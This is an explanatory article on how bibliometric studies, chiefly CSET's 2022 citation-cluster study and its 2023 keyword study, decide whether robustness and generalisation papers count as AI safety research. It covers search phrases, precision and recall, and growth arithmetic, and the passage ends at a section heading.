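# How counts of AI safety research treat robustness and generalisation papers

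## Why robustness and generalisation papers are hard to place

AI safety research aims to find, prevent and limit unintended or harmful behaviour in AI systems. Since 2022, several groups have tried to measure how much of this research exists through bibliometric mapping, which means counting and grouping a field's publications. Every count needs a rule for which publications belong, and there is no ready-made one. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University notes that AI safety has no authoritative journal and no single category in the leading research repositories.

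The hardest papers to place are about whether a model keeps working when conditions change or someone attacks it. Many people regard this as a central safety problem, but many others work on it to improve a product or raise a test score. Whether to count these papers matters because safety is a small field, "still a drop in the bucket" of AI research according to ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, an April 2024 post. Including even a moderately sized neighbouring literature can change the total a great deal.

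### Four ways of picking the papers

The simplest method is a keyword search, which collects every paper whose title or abstract contains a word from a chosen list. Anybody can repeat the search, but its results are unreliable. An abstract that mentions "robustness checks" on a statistical result matches the word "robustness" and may have nothing to do with safety, while a paper on how well a vision model works in fog may contain none of the listed words.

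Citation clusters avoid the vocabulary problem by grouping papers that cite one another, whatever words they use. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) used this method in a 2022 brief. Its analysts searched a map of clusters for those related to robustness, interpretability (understanding the inner workings of a model) and reward learning (having a model learn what its objective should be). The drawback is that analysts have to include or exclude each cluster as a whole.

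A trained classifier classifies each paper individually. People label a sample of papers using a written definition, and developers train a model on those labels to reproduce the people's judgements across a whole database. ETO's count uses a classifier of this kind.

Since 2025, some groups have given the definition directly to a language model. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used DeepSeek V4 Flash to sort 55,794 papers from three machine-learning conferences, each into one of four classes, based on their titles and abstracts. The safety class covers only frontier systems and misalignment, and reliability has a separate class.

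All of these methods still require someone to decide whether robustness counts as safety research. They do this when they write the word list, choose the clusters, label papers by hand or write the prompt, and a reader who sees only the final total cannot tell what they decided.

### What the papers are about

Robustness is how well an AI system keeps working under attack, noise or unfamiliar conditions.

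Research on adversarial robustness studies adversarial examples, which are inputs that somebody has altered to make a model fail. For example, a criminal might rewrite a piece of malware so that an AI-based detector lets it through. Much of the research allows the attacker only a small change. Given a classifier f and an input x with correct label y, the attacker looks for a change δ, with size ‖δ‖ₚ no greater than some limit ε, such that f(x + δ) ≠ y. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) urged researchers to look beyond small changes, since malware need not resemble any harmless program to get past a detector.

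A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. A speech recogniser trained on clean recordings does badly on noisy ones, and is often highly confident in its wrong transcriptions. Amodei, Olah and colleagues had seen this happen while training speech systems. Their paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), says that a model should often perform well on the data it meets in use, and that there should be some signal when it performs badly.

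Providing that signal is a separate research topic. Out-of-distribution detectors flag data from outside the training distribution. If a classifier for chest X-rays receives a picture of a knee, the detector sends the picture to a doctor and the system gives no diagnosis. The detector can work well even if the classifier's guesses about knees remain worthless.

Generalisation is the loosest of these terms. It means performance on data or situations not seen in training, as when a digit recogniser reads handwriting it has never processed before. Most machine-learning papers report roughly this kind of test, so a count that admitted every paper on generalisation would include much of the field. But the term also covers failures close to the central concerns of AI alignment. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a digital assistant that books flights competently but to the wrong destination. Its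 skills carried over to the new situation but its goal did not, which alignment researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

### How safety agendas took the work in

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, is about accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. Robustness to distribution shift is one of its five problems. The others are avoiding side effects, avoiding reward hacking (where a system scores well by a trick that defeats the purpose), overseeing systems when human feedback is scarce, and exploring safely. The running example is an office-cleaning robot, which might use harsh chemicals that worked on a factory floor, or wash the office pets with soap.

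"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) lists five research problems, including robustness to distributional shift, which occurs when a system meets data unlike its training data. Deliberate attacks are not one of the five. They appear near the end of the paper, as "security", in a list of related topics that also contains privacy and fairness. Anyone who takes the list of five literally will count a paper on noisy speech and leave out a paper on adversarial examples.

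Amodei and colleagues also acknowledged a sizable earlier literature on distribution shift, and several of the methods they reviewed belong to general statistics and econometrics. One of these, importance weighting, assumes that only the mix of inputs changes between training and use, so that p₀(y|x) = p*(y|x), and gives each training example the weight p*(x)/p₀(x). If noisy recordings are four times as common in use as in training, each noisy training recording counts four times. Nothing in the formula refers to accidents, so a paper that improved it could pass as safety research or as statistics, perhaps depending only on its introduction.

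In 2018 Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues at DeepMind divided safety into specification, robustness and assurance. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) illustrates the division with a robot vacuum cleaner. If the robot is rewarded for collecting dirt and punctures its bag to collect the same dirt again, that is a specification problem. If it breaks a vase because its training data contained no vases, that is a robustness problem. Assurance concerns whether people can understand the robot's control policy and switch it off. CSET drew on this scheme for organising research when it chose the three areas to count in its 2022 brief. Its definition of robustness covers both deliberate attacks and out-of-distribution failures.

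By 2021, work on attacks was clearly part of the field. Hendrycks and colleagues named four areas: robustness, monitoring, alignment, and external safety, which covers risks in how people handle AI systems. They put adversaries and rare events under robustness but out-of-distribution detection under monitoring, so a count based on this agenda that included only its robustness branch would miss the detection papers.

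They also gave a reason for treating attacks as more than a security matter. When one neural network scores behaviour and developers train another system to get high scores, training pushes that system towards any behaviour the scorer overrates, much as an attacker hunts for inputs that a classifier gets wrong. A scorer that withstands attack is therefore harder to game. This is probably the best argument for counting adversarial robustness as safety, though it applies much better to work on learned reward functions than to another defence of an image classifier.

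Current agendas still include robustness. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists adversarial robustness among its research topics and cites a competition that produced over 60,000 successful exploits against 19 AI systems. It defines robust systems as ones that handle unfamiliar inputs as well as adversarial ones. But its scope is mainly general-purpose AI, and it excludes narrow systems such as self-driving cars. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues used self-driving cars, and the many odd forms a stop sign can take, to explain why robustness matters. A paper on recognising tilted stop signs therefore counts as safety research under the 2021 agenda but is out of scope under the 2026 one, even though the meaning of "robustness" has hardly changed.

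### The ordinary reason for the same work

Companies have a commercial reason to fix a speech recogniser that fails on accents. Amodei and colleagues thought their own proposed experiment on noisy and accented speech would have obvious practical value. Hendrycks and colleagues argued that developers have incentives to make systems partly robust, but only weak incentives to prepare for rare events outside past experience. That suggests counting work on rare and severe failures and excluding work on routine reliability. The distinction is sensible but hard to apply, because readers can seldom tell from an abstract reporting better accuracy on corrupted images which kind of failure the writer had in mind.

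General progress also improves robustness, even when nobody is aiming for it. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, observe that pretraining, the broad first stage of training, makes models both more accurate and more robust. In their data on image models, those with higher ordinary accuracy tend to be better at detecting anomalous inputs, although some methods improve detection without raising accuracy. They advise safety researchers to report both measures and to show that a method improves safety more than ordinary progress would have.

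Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) turned that advice into a test in *Safetywashing*. They took the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks and extracted the first principal component, the direction along which the models differ most. They used each model's position along it as its capabilities score, and calculated the rank correlation between this score and the models' results on each safety benchmark. A high correlation means that the benchmark mostly measures general ability; they treated anything below 40% as low. Many safety benchmarks had high correlations, and *Safetywashing* names robustness to distribution shift as a research topic that may not be distinct enough from general capability.

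The test has two drawbacks as a rule for counting papers. It needs results from dozens of models, which a title and abstract do not provide. It would also affect much more than robustness papers. MT-Bench, a common measure of how well chatbots satisfy human preferences, had a correlation of 78.7%, so anyone who excluded distribution shift on these grounds would also have to scrutinise much alignment work.

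Some safety researchers set adversarial robustness aside for a different reason. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, says that mainstream machine learning already gives the area significant attention but has made only modest progress, and favours alignment methods that tolerate vulnerable models. This is advice about where extra effort would do most good. A funder looking for neglected work may want to exclude such papers from the total, while someone asking how much work exists on making AI safe may want to include them.

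### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure how well a method applies a given definition of safety research. Precision is the share of papers the method labels as safety that meet the definition. Recall is the share of papers meeting the definition that the method finds.

Take an invented collection of 1,000 papers, of which 100 meet the definition. A method labels 120 papers as safety, and 84 of these are correct. Its precision is 84/120, or 70%, and its recall is 84/100, or 84%. The total of 120 is too high by a fifth. In general,

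labelled papers = true papers × recall ÷ precision,

and here 100 × 0.84 ÷ 0.70 = 120. If precision and recall happen to be equal, the errors cancel and the total comes out exactly right, even when the list contains many wrong papers. An accurate total is therefore weak evidence that a method sorts robustness papers well.

Precision and recall also depend on the definition of safety research. Suppose that 40 of the 100 safety papers are about robustness and that the method found 35 of them. If a narrower definition excludes all 40, only 60 papers qualify, and the method has found 49 of them. Recall drops only from 84% to 82%, but precision drops from 70% to 41%, even though the method still returns the same 120 papers. A published precision figure is therefore of little use to a reader who defines safety research differently. Thresholds inside a method depend on the definition too. When ETO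 built its classifier, it kept only labelling rules with at least 74% precision, measured against its own broad definition.

### Size and growth

Leaving robustness out of a count always makes the field smaller or leaves it the same size. The effect on growth can go either way. If each paper belongs to exactly one part of the field, the growth of the whole over a period is the average of the parts' growth rates, weighted by their shares in the first year:

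G = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ

Here G is the growth of the whole, gᵢ is the growth of part i, and wᵢ is that part's share of papers at the start.

A hypothetical field has 1,000 papers in its first year, 600 of them on robustness. Five years later, robustness has grown by 50%, to 900 papers, and the rest of the field by 200%, to 1,200. The whole field has grown by 110%, from 1,000 papers to 2,100, which is the average of the two growth rates weighted by first-year share (0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 200% = 110%). Excluding robustness papers reduces the final count by 43%, to 1,200, but raises measured growth from 110% to 200%.

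Weighting by first-year shares gives the correct total growth over a period, but not the correct compound annual rate. In the example, the annual rates are about 8.4% for robustness and 24.6% for the rest. Their weighted average is 14.9%, but the whole field grew by 16.0% a year because the faster-growing part made up more of the total each year.

Excluding a topic from a count of safety papers raises the growth rate only if that topic grew more slowly than the field as a whole, and at least one broad group that includes robustness has recently grown faster. In the count from *Whose Safety?* (2026), robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling together rose from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025, while all other topics fell from 82% to 40%. Without this group, the field grew by about half the multiple it did with the group included (0.40 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 0.49). Because the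 group covers more than robustness, this figure doesn't show how excluding robustness alone would change the growth rate.

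## Citation clusters: CSET's 2022 study of three areas of AI safety

Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, counted safety papers using CSET's Map of Science, which groups the world's research literature into citation clusters. They found 15,197 papers in eight clusters. Three of the clusters, with 6,154 papers, were about robustness. But the search phrases they chose left almost no way for research on distribution shift to be counted.

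### How the map groups papers

CSET's *Creating a Map of Science and Measuring the Role of AI* (2021) defines a research cluster as a set of publications that cite one another more than they cite publications in other clusters, and nobody picks the topics in advance.

Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues (2021), in *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth*, explain how CSET built the clusters. They merged four large databases, removed duplicates, and started with the roughly 55 million papers that had at least one reference and at least one citation. They then ran the Leiden algorithm, which searches for the grouping with the highest modularity. Modularity compares the share of citation links that fall inside clusters with the share that would do so by chance. In its usual form it is

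Q = Σ [ L꜀/m − (d꜀/2m)² ],

where m is the number of links in the whole network, L꜀ is the number inside cluster c, and d꜀ is the number of link ends attached to papers in that cluster. Imagine six papers in two groups of three. Every paper is linked to the others in its group, and a single citation connects the groups, which makes seven links. Treating the groups as two clusters gives 2 × (3/7 − (7/14)²), or about 0.36. Treating them as one gives 7/7 − (14/14)², which is zero, so the algorithm keeps them apart.

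To set the size of the clusters, the CSET team tried 20 settings and chose the one that came closest to an average of several hundred papers per cluster. They then broke up every cluster with fewer than 50 papers and moved each of its papers to the remaining cluster it shared the most links with. This produced 126,915 clusters containing 104.9 million papers. With a different target size, the algorithm might have merged the three robustness clusters or split the largest of them.

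As a check, Rahkovsky and colleagues looked at review articles, defined as papers with between 100 and 1,000 references. On average, only about 24% of a review's references were in the same cluster as the review. Some scatter is natural because reviews cover a wide range of work, but the figure suggests that a research topic often extends well beyond one cluster. A count based on a few clusters will miss any relevant papers in the others. The average barely changed when the team reran the algorithm from different random starting points, though they reported that the make-up of the AI clusters varied from run to run.

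### From search phrases to eight clusters

Toner and Acharya began with three documents that summarise AI safety research: DeepMind's 2018 post on specification, robustness and assurance, a list of research topics from the funder Open Philanthropy, and a 2018 literature review on the safety of artificial general intelligence. They used these documents and the papers cited in them to draw up search phrases for robustness, interpretability and reward learning. They then listed the 42 clusters in which at least 5% of papers contained one of the phrases and at least 50% were about AI.

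The 5% rule is deliberately generous. A cluster of 967 papers qualifies if 49 of them match, whatever vocabulary the other 918 use. CSET later searched the same map for research on trustworthy AI and set the threshold at 25%, as ETO's *Who cares about trust?* describes.

To identify AI papers for the 50% rule, CSET used a classifier trained on papers that researchers had filed under AI and machine-learning categories on the preprint server arXiv, and a keyword search for papers in Chinese. The rule strongly favours computer science. According to CSET's *Locating AI Research in the Map of Science* (2021), 95% of clusters with between 50% and 75% AI papers were in computer science, as were 99% of those above 75%. A study of whether a crop-yield model still works in a new climate could easily be in an agricultural cluster that has too few AI papers to meet the rule.

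Next, Toner and Acharya read 20 to 30 recent titles from each of the 42 clusters: the ten most cited papers, the ten most closely connected to the rest of the cluster, and up to ten reviews. They removed clusters mainly about other things, such as spelling correction, visual navigation and electronic health records, which left 13. For each of these, they read a random sample of titles and abstracts large enough to estimate the share of relevant papers to within about ten percentage points. They dropped any cluster where that share was below 40%, leaving eight.

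The choice of 40% as the cutoff made little difference. The five clusters that failed had between 12% and 28% relevant papers, and the lowest estimate for any cluster that passed was 56%, so any cutoff between 28% and 56% would have selected the same eight. All five that failed were candidates for interpretability, and every robustness cluster that reached this stage passed. The size of the robustness count therefore depended on the earlier steps, especially the search phrases.

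### The phrase they left out

The DeepMind post names three problems under robustness: distributional shift, adversarial inputs and unsafe exploration. Toner and Acharya searched for the second and third. They left out "distributional shift" because researchers use it across many areas of machine learning. Their full list for robustness was:

- "adversarial learning", "adversarial example" and "machine learning security"
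- "safe exploration"
- "safety margin", "error correction" and "graceful degradation"
- "failsafe", "fail-safe" and "fail safe"

The first three phrases concern attacks. Safe exploration is about systems that learn by trial and error without doing damage, and the remaining phrases come from general engineering. None of the phrases refers to unfamiliar data, and "robustness" is not on the list. A paper on how well a vision model works in fog could be counted only if enough other papers in its cluster used the listed phrases.

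This does happen with some topics. Neither "data poisoning" (tampering with training data) nor "backdoor" is on the list, yet one of the robustness clusters contains research on both. This is presumably because people who study these attacks also cite the literature on adversarial examples. Researchers on distribution shift, who often build on work in statistics, have less reason to cite that literature.

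Some of the phrases that Toner and Acharya kept are broad too. "Error correction" is a standard term in communications engineering, and it may be why spelling correction is on the list of 42. "Adversarial learning" can also mean training two neural networks against each other to generate images. For interpretability they searched for "transparency", a word used in every discipline. Treating "transparency" differently can reasonably be defended, because most of its irrelevant uses are outside AI and the 50% rule removes them. The rule does not remove the other uses of "distributional shift", because nearly all of them are within machine learning.

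Even so, Toner and Acharya could have included the phrase. If it is spread thinly over machine learning, few clusters would reach 5%, and they were going to screen the candidates by hand anyway. The later 40% cut would have been the harder problem. Because their definition of robustness includes out-of-distribution failures, a cluster about adapting models to new data might well have passed it, and one or two large clusters like this could have changed the total considerably.

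Some later evidence suggests that such research forms its own clusters. ETO searched a newer version of the map in 2024, using its own broader definition of safety, and out-of-distribution detection was among the themes of the most notable clusters. The map had changed by then, so this doesn't show that Toner and Acharya would have found the same cluster in 2021.

Even *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is missing from the count. It belongs to a ninth cluster, which mixes 1,268 papers on AI risk, superintelligence and the future of AI. Only Ray Kurzweil's popular book *The Singularity Is Near* has more citations in that cluster. Toner and Acharya estimated that 41% of the cluster was relevant, just above their cutoff. They described it in an appendix but didn't count it, because fewer than half of its papers were about AI.

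### What the eight clusters contain

The last column below shows each cluster's size multiplied by the share of papers that Toner and Acharya judged relevant to its area. The main text and appendix give different estimates for two of the reward-learning clusters, so the table shows both, with the main text's figure first.

| Area | Main contents | Papers | Relevant | Relevant papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
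| Robustness | Adversarial examples | 4,406 | 96% | 4,230 |
| Robustness | Adversarial examples, data poisoning, backdoors | 967 | 82% | 793 |
| Robustness | Testing and verification | 781 | 79% | 617 |
| Interpretability | Making models, especially neural networks, easier to understand | 3,521 | 86% | 3,028 |
| Interpretability | Extracting decision rules from neural networks | 1,483 | 79% | 1,172 |
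| Reward learning | Robots learning from and working with people | 2,252 | 68% | 1,531 |
| Reward learning | Inferring goals from human behaviour and feedback | 1,352 | 81% or 56% | 1,095 or 757 |
| Reward learning | People teaching robots | 435 | 62% or 59% | 270 or 257 |

The relevance estimates measure precision, which is highest for robustness. About 92% of the papers in its three clusters are relevant, compared with 84% for interpretability and 63% to 72% for reward learning. Toner and Acharya called robustness the clearest and most cohesive of the three areas. They did not estimate recall for any area, and recall is probably poor for robustness if the definition includes failures on unfamiliar data.

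One cluster, almost entirely about adversarial examples, holds 72% of the robustness papers and 29% of all papers in the study. The testing and verification cluster comes closest to covering accidental failures, but it has only 781 papers, some of which are also about adversarial examples.

Toner and Acharya suggested that the prestige of adversarial examples may have led researchers to neglect related problems. These clusters are weak evidence for that, though it may be true. Toner and Acharya searched for "adversarial example" but not "distributional shift", so they would have found many papers on the first and few on the second whatever the balance in the literature.

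### The count without robustness

The three robustness clusters contain 6,154 of the 15,197 papers, or 40%, so removing them leaves 9,043. Toner and Acharya compared their full total with the 1.9 million papers in all clusters that were more than half AI, and concluded that safety might be less than 1% of AI research. The share is 0.80%, or 0.48% without the robustness clusters.

These figures count every paper in a cluster, including the irrelevant ones. Using the relevance estimates as weights gives smaller totals and makes robustness a larger part of them:

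| Method | All eight clusters | Without robustness | Part removed | Share of AI papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every paper | 15,197 | 9,043 | 40% | 0.80% → 0.48% |
| Weighted, main text | 12,736 | 7,096 | 44% | 0.67% → 0.37% |
| Weighted, appendix | 12,384 | 6,745 | 46% | 0.65% → 0.35% |

The disagreement between the main text and the appendix matters little here, since it changes the total by only about 350 papers. But their estimates for the cluster on inferring goals are 25 points apart, far more than the stated margin of ten points, so one of them is probably a mistake. Sampling error in the robustness estimates would also have little effect. If all three were ten points too high, the share removed would be 41% instead of 44%.

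The weighted shares in the last column are somewhat too low, because the 1.9 million papers include some that aren't about AI and the weighting doesn't remove them. The choice of comparison group has a larger effect. Rahkovsky and colleagues, who required a cluster to have at least 20 papers in the latest year as well as an AI majority, counted 600 clusters and 1.03 million papers. The eight clusters make up 1.5% of AI research by that count, or 0.9% without robustness. Excluding robustness but using the smaller comparison group therefore gives a slightly higher share than Toner and Acharya got with robustness included.

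Excluding robustness also lowers the count's overall precision, from 84% to 78% using the main text's estimates, or from 81% to 75% using the appendix's. A quarter of the remaining papers belong to the largest reward-learning cluster, which is mostly about robots that copy human demonstrations. Toner and Acharya called their decision to include this kind of research borderline, since much of it didn't seem to be moving towards better ways of telling machines what people want. They thought reward learning as a whole might fit the idea of AI safety less well than robustness does. Anyone who excludes robustness because many of its papers have ordinary motives would have to consider whether to exclude these robot papers for the same reason.

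### Growth

The robustness clusters contain almost no papers from before 2014. That year Szegedy and colleagues published "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", which showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make a network label a school bus as an ostrich. Publication in the clusters grew slowly from about 2015 and very quickly from about 2017.

Reward learning has a longer history. Its three most cited papers date from 2000, 2004 and 2009, and papers in its clusters were already appearing steadily in the early 2010s. The clusters grew in the second half of the decade too, but less sharply. Toner and Acharya thought this might be because interest in robotics had been steadier than interest in deep learning.

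The brief shows yearly output as line charts without totals, so an exact recalculation isn't possible. Leaving out robustness would probably lower the field's measured growth over the 2010s, because robustness research started from almost nothing. In an invented example, if robustness rises from 10 papers a year to 1,000 while everything else rises from 500 to 1,500, the whole field grows by 390%. Without robustness it grows by 200%, even though robustness was only 2% of the field at the start.

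Leaving robustness out of the count would also make China's part in safety research look smaller. The United States led in all three areas. Chinese output in robustness grew rapidly between 2018 and 2020, but China was far behind the United States in interpretability and third in reward learning. The European Union was second in both.

In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Acharya (2022) asked how meaningful the growth was, given that AI research as a whole was also growing fast. Research on adversarial examples has continued. Nicholas Carlini, who co-wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, kept a list of papers on the subject that had 13,697 entries when it stopped updating in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. A group at Waseda trained a classifier on the list to continue it, and had added another 2,806 papers by 1 September 2026. The combined 16,503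 papers outnumber all those in the eight clusters. The list and the clusters select papers by different rules, so the figures don't give a growth rate, but a new study using the same search phrases would very likely find that adversarial examples still made up a large part of its total.

### A map that keeps changing

Toner and Acharya asked readers to treat their work as a first look that involved many subjective judgements. Every cluster includes some papers they wouldn't call safety research, and they thought plenty of relevant papers were probably in clusters they hadn't selected. For example, a paper on reward learning that uses deep reinforcement learning might be in a cluster about reinforcement learning in general. They estimated relevance only from papers with English titles and abstracts, although they repeated some searches with Chinese translations of their phrases and found no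 further clusters.

CSET also warned that the clusters don't last. By the time the brief came out, none of its eight clusters existed in its original form, because CSET had rebuilt the map in August 2021, after choosing them. The brief gives the closest match to each one on the new map.

In December 2025 ETO changed its clustering method. ETO's *Big changes to the Map of Science* explains that using citations alone had sometimes grouped papers on very different subjects because one cited another, so the algorithm now also uses the similarity of titles and abstracts. The nearly 92,000 new clusters don't correspond one to one with the old ones. ETO's *Documentation* for the cluster dataset says that each such update creates the clusters anew, so nobody can follow a cluster from one version of the map to the next. Researchers could repeat Toner and Acharya's four steps today, but they couldn't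 update the 2022 figures by adding recent papers to the same eight clusters. They might also get a different answer about distribution shift, since papers that share its vocabulary may now be grouped together even if they rarely cite one another.

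## Keywords: CSET's 2023 study of trustworthy AI

In July 2023 CSET published a second study, Toney and Probasco's *Who Cares About Trust?*, which began with a search for 13 terms connected with trustworthy AI in the titles and abstracts of AI papers from 2010 to 2021. The search found 322,209 papers, or 14% of AI research, whereas Toner and Acharya's eight clusters came to less than 1%. The second total should be larger, because trustworthy AI is broader than AI safety and includes privacy and fairness. But some of the difference comes from words like "robustness", which are used throughout machine learning.

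### Thirteen words from a risk framework

The terms come from the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CSET had already used the search in a report published a month earlier, *The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI*. The title refers to a film character who doubts that another man knows what his favourite word means. Probasco, Toney and Curlee (2023) suspected that policymakers and researchers had the same trouble with words like "safety".

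CSET started with 2,324,124 papers that its classifier had labelled as AI research, and kept every paper that contained at least one of its search terms. It left out two of NIST's terms, "valid" and "accurate", because almost all AI research aims for valid results and accurate performance. A search for "accurate" had returned papers on house prices and wildfires. CSET included "robustness", although NIST mentions it only while explaining what "valid and reliable" means.

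### What the papers meant by the words

Probasco and colleagues read the titles and abstracts of the 50 most cited papers from 2021 containing each term, 650 in all, to see how researchers used the terms. About half of the "safety" papers used AI to make something else safer, such as a system that detects whether people are wearing safety helmets. A third of the "reliability" papers were about the reliability of things other than AI, including a tunnel-boring machine. Eight "security" papers mentioned the word only in passing, such as one on monitoring crops that gave food security as its motivation. Nearly two-thirds of the "bias" papers used the word for a technical part of a model, such as its "inductive bias", the assumptions that allow it to learn from limited examples.

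"Robustness" causes a different problem. Most of the 50 papers used the word roughly as NIST does, but often as one of several measures for comparing a new method with its rivals. For example, a paper might propose a new method of federated learning, which trains a model on data that stay on many separate devices, and report that it is more robust than earlier methods. That paper would use the word in NIST's sense but still be about federated learning. A search could exclude the phrase "safety helmet", but excluding phrases found in this paper could also remove papers devoted to robustness, which might contain the same sentence.

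Probasco and colleagues didn't say how many of the 50 papers were mainly about robustness, a figure anyone counting safety research would need. Their reason for dropping "accurate" seems to apply almost as well to "robustness".

CSET's 2023 study includes a warning that its totals show how often words appear, and that highly cited papers may not be typical. The warning is weaker in a later conference paper on the same collection, *Trust Issues* (Toney-Wails, Curlee and Probasco, 2024). *Trust Issues* describes the 322,209 publications as "focused on trustworthy AI-related research", which a word search cannot establish.

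### How widely the words are spread

Toney and Probasco expected the most common terms to be spread across AI research and the rarer ones to belong to particular topics. For each term, they counted how many of about 166,000 citation clusters contained at least one AI paper that used it. The last column below gives each count as a share of all the clusters.

| Term | Clusters | Share of clusters |
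|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 15,103 | 9.1% |
| Safety | 9,120 | 5.5% |
| Robustness | 8,758 | 5.3% |
| Bias | 7,334 | 4.4% |
| Security | 6,882 | 4.1% |
| Interpretability | 4,070 | 2.5% |
| Trust | 3,823 | 2.3% |
| Privacy | 2,620 | 1.6% |
| Transparency | 1,867 | 1.1% |
| Explainability | 1,802 | 1.1% |
| Resilience | 1,188 | 0.7% |
| Fairness | 958 | 0.6% |
| Accountability | 608 | 0.4% |

"Robustness" appears in nine times as many clusters as "fairness". CSET concluded that reliability, safety and robustness are concerns across much of AI research, while fairness is closer to a research area of its own.

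They are probably right, but the table is weaker evidence than it looks, because a common word will turn up in more clusters than a rare one. Toney-Wails and colleagues report that 14,812 papers used "reliability" in 2021 and 276 used "accountability". Dividing the cluster counts by these figures gives about 1.0 cluster per paper for "reliability" and 2.2 for "accountability", which would make "accountability" the more scattered word. This is only a rough check, since the cluster counts cover more than one year. A proper test would compare how the papers using each word are distributed among the clusters.

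### What the 25% threshold keeps

Toney and Probasco next selected the clusters in which at least 25% of papers contained one of the 13 terms. They took this threshold from earlier CSET work, which described clusters with between 25% and 50% AI papers as having "significant AI contributions". Nobody had tested it on trustworthy AI. Since 14% of all AI papers contain one of the terms, the threshold is a little less than twice the average rate.

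Eighteen clusters did, and they classed six of these as research on adversarial attacks:

- adversarial examples in general (50% of papers contain a term)
- backdoors and data poisoning (41%)
- attacks on systems that process text (40%)
- face morphing, which blends photographs of different people to fool face recognition (28%)
- other ways of fooling face recognition (28%)
- ways of fooling iris recognition (25%)

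The last three are about the security of identity checks. Many people would call them trustworthy AI, but fewer would call them AI safety.

Unlike Toner and Acharya, Toney and Probasco searched for "robustness", a word that researchers on distribution shift often use. Even so, none of the 18 clusters has distribution shift or generalisation among its listed key concepts. The nearest is probably one on estimating a model's uncertainty, at 30%, since a high uncertainty estimate can alert users to unfamiliar data.

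The 25% threshold may explain this. Suppose a cluster contains 1,000 papers on making vision models work with new cameras. If 240 of them use one of the terms and the rest use "adaptation" or "transfer", the cluster falls below the threshold and none of its papers are counted. If 250 papers in another cluster of 1,000 mention robustness as a test result, all 1,000 are counted, even if none is mainly about robustness. Robustness research spread thinly, with a few papers in each of thousands of clusters, cannot reach 25% unless other papers in those clusters use the terms too.

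The Emerging Technology Observatory put the size of the 18 clusters at 29,858 articles over five years, very close to the 30,000 or so in its own count of AI safety articles. Even if 60% of the articles in the clusters contained one of the terms, that would be about 18,000, or 6% of the 322,209 papers the search found. The periods don't match exactly, but the great majority of those papers must be outside the 18 clusters. The threshold therefore removes both the helmet detectors and whatever robustness research is scattered through ordinary machine learning.

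Excluding robustness would also affect the two versions of the count differently. Removing the six attack clusters would leave 12 clusters. Removing the word "robustness" from the search would probably lose most of the papers that contain it, because 88% of all papers found have only one of the 13 terms. But the search would still find some of the best-known research on adversarial examples. "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", which launched the subject, matched on "interpretable", and "Adversarial Examples in the Physical World" matched on "security".

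### More research, or more use of a word?

The main cluster on adversarial examples began to grow quickly around 2017. Over the same period, the share of its papers containing one of the 13 terms rose from 25% to 57%. A word search finds only the papers that contain a term, so this rise makes the cluster's growth look 2.28 times as large (57 ÷ 25). If the cluster's yearly output grew tenfold, the number of papers found would grow almost 23-fold.

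The cluster's growth reflects more research, because its membership doesn't depend on wording. The rise from 25% to 57% in the share of its papers containing a search term is mostly a change in how researchers described their work. If nearly all the papers in this cluster were relevant to robustness, as in the similar one that Toner and Acharya sampled, that share is roughly the word search's recall on this topic. The search would then have found about a quarter of the relevant papers at first and a little over half by 2021.

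Some of the change in wording may reflect a shift in the research from discovering attacks to measuring and building defences, which gave researchers more reason to write "robustness". But the share also rose from 24% to 45% in a cluster on federated learning and from 42% to 63% in one on explainable AI, which suggests that the vocabulary of trustworthy AI was spreading more generally.

Conferences may have encouraged this. Probasco and colleagues examined calls for papers from 11 leading AI conferences and found that none mentioned robustness in 2019, while three did in 2020. One of them, the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), requires authors to choose from a list of official keywords. AAAI added "robustness" to the list in 2020 and "safety" in 2021.

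Across the whole collection, papers with one of the terms have increased faster than AI papers overall, especially since 2016. Nobody has worked out how much of the difference comes from new research and how much from new wording.

### Why "generalisation" would be worse

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) defines "robustness or generalizability" together as a system's ability to maintain its performance in a variety of circumstances. CSET searched for only the first of these terms. A paper that tests this ability but calls it generalisation therefore counts only if it also contains one of CSET's search terms.

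Adding "generalisation" to the list would remove the inconsistency but add a great many irrelevant papers. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) identifies generalisability as one of ten popular values, or qualities that researchers present as desirable, in computer science abstracts. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) reports that Birhane and colleagues found it among the most common values in 100 highly cited machine-learning papers. *Research Borderlands* (2025) includes a list of such values that treats generalisation, adaptability and robustness as names for the same one. So many researchers use the word to recommend their work that it has the same fault as "accurate", which CSET dropped.

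A word search can also miss a lot of generalisation research. For *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), reviewers searched the ACL Anthology, an archive of papers on language processing, for "generalise", "generalisation" and their American spellings. They classified 619 experiments from 449 papers. They thought they had probably missed research on carrying skills from one language to another, because researchers in that area often write "transfer" instead. Their search was also poor at finding studies of fairness.

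Even among the papers the reviewers did find, there was a surprisingly large share in which researchers said they tested generalisation but did not consider how the test data differed from the training data. That share had grown over the previous few years. The reviewers treated robustness as one type of generalisation, the second most common after performance on a new domain. A count that accepts "robustness" and rejects "generalisation" could therefore include one experiment and exclude a very similar one because the researchers used different words.

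### Combining words with citations

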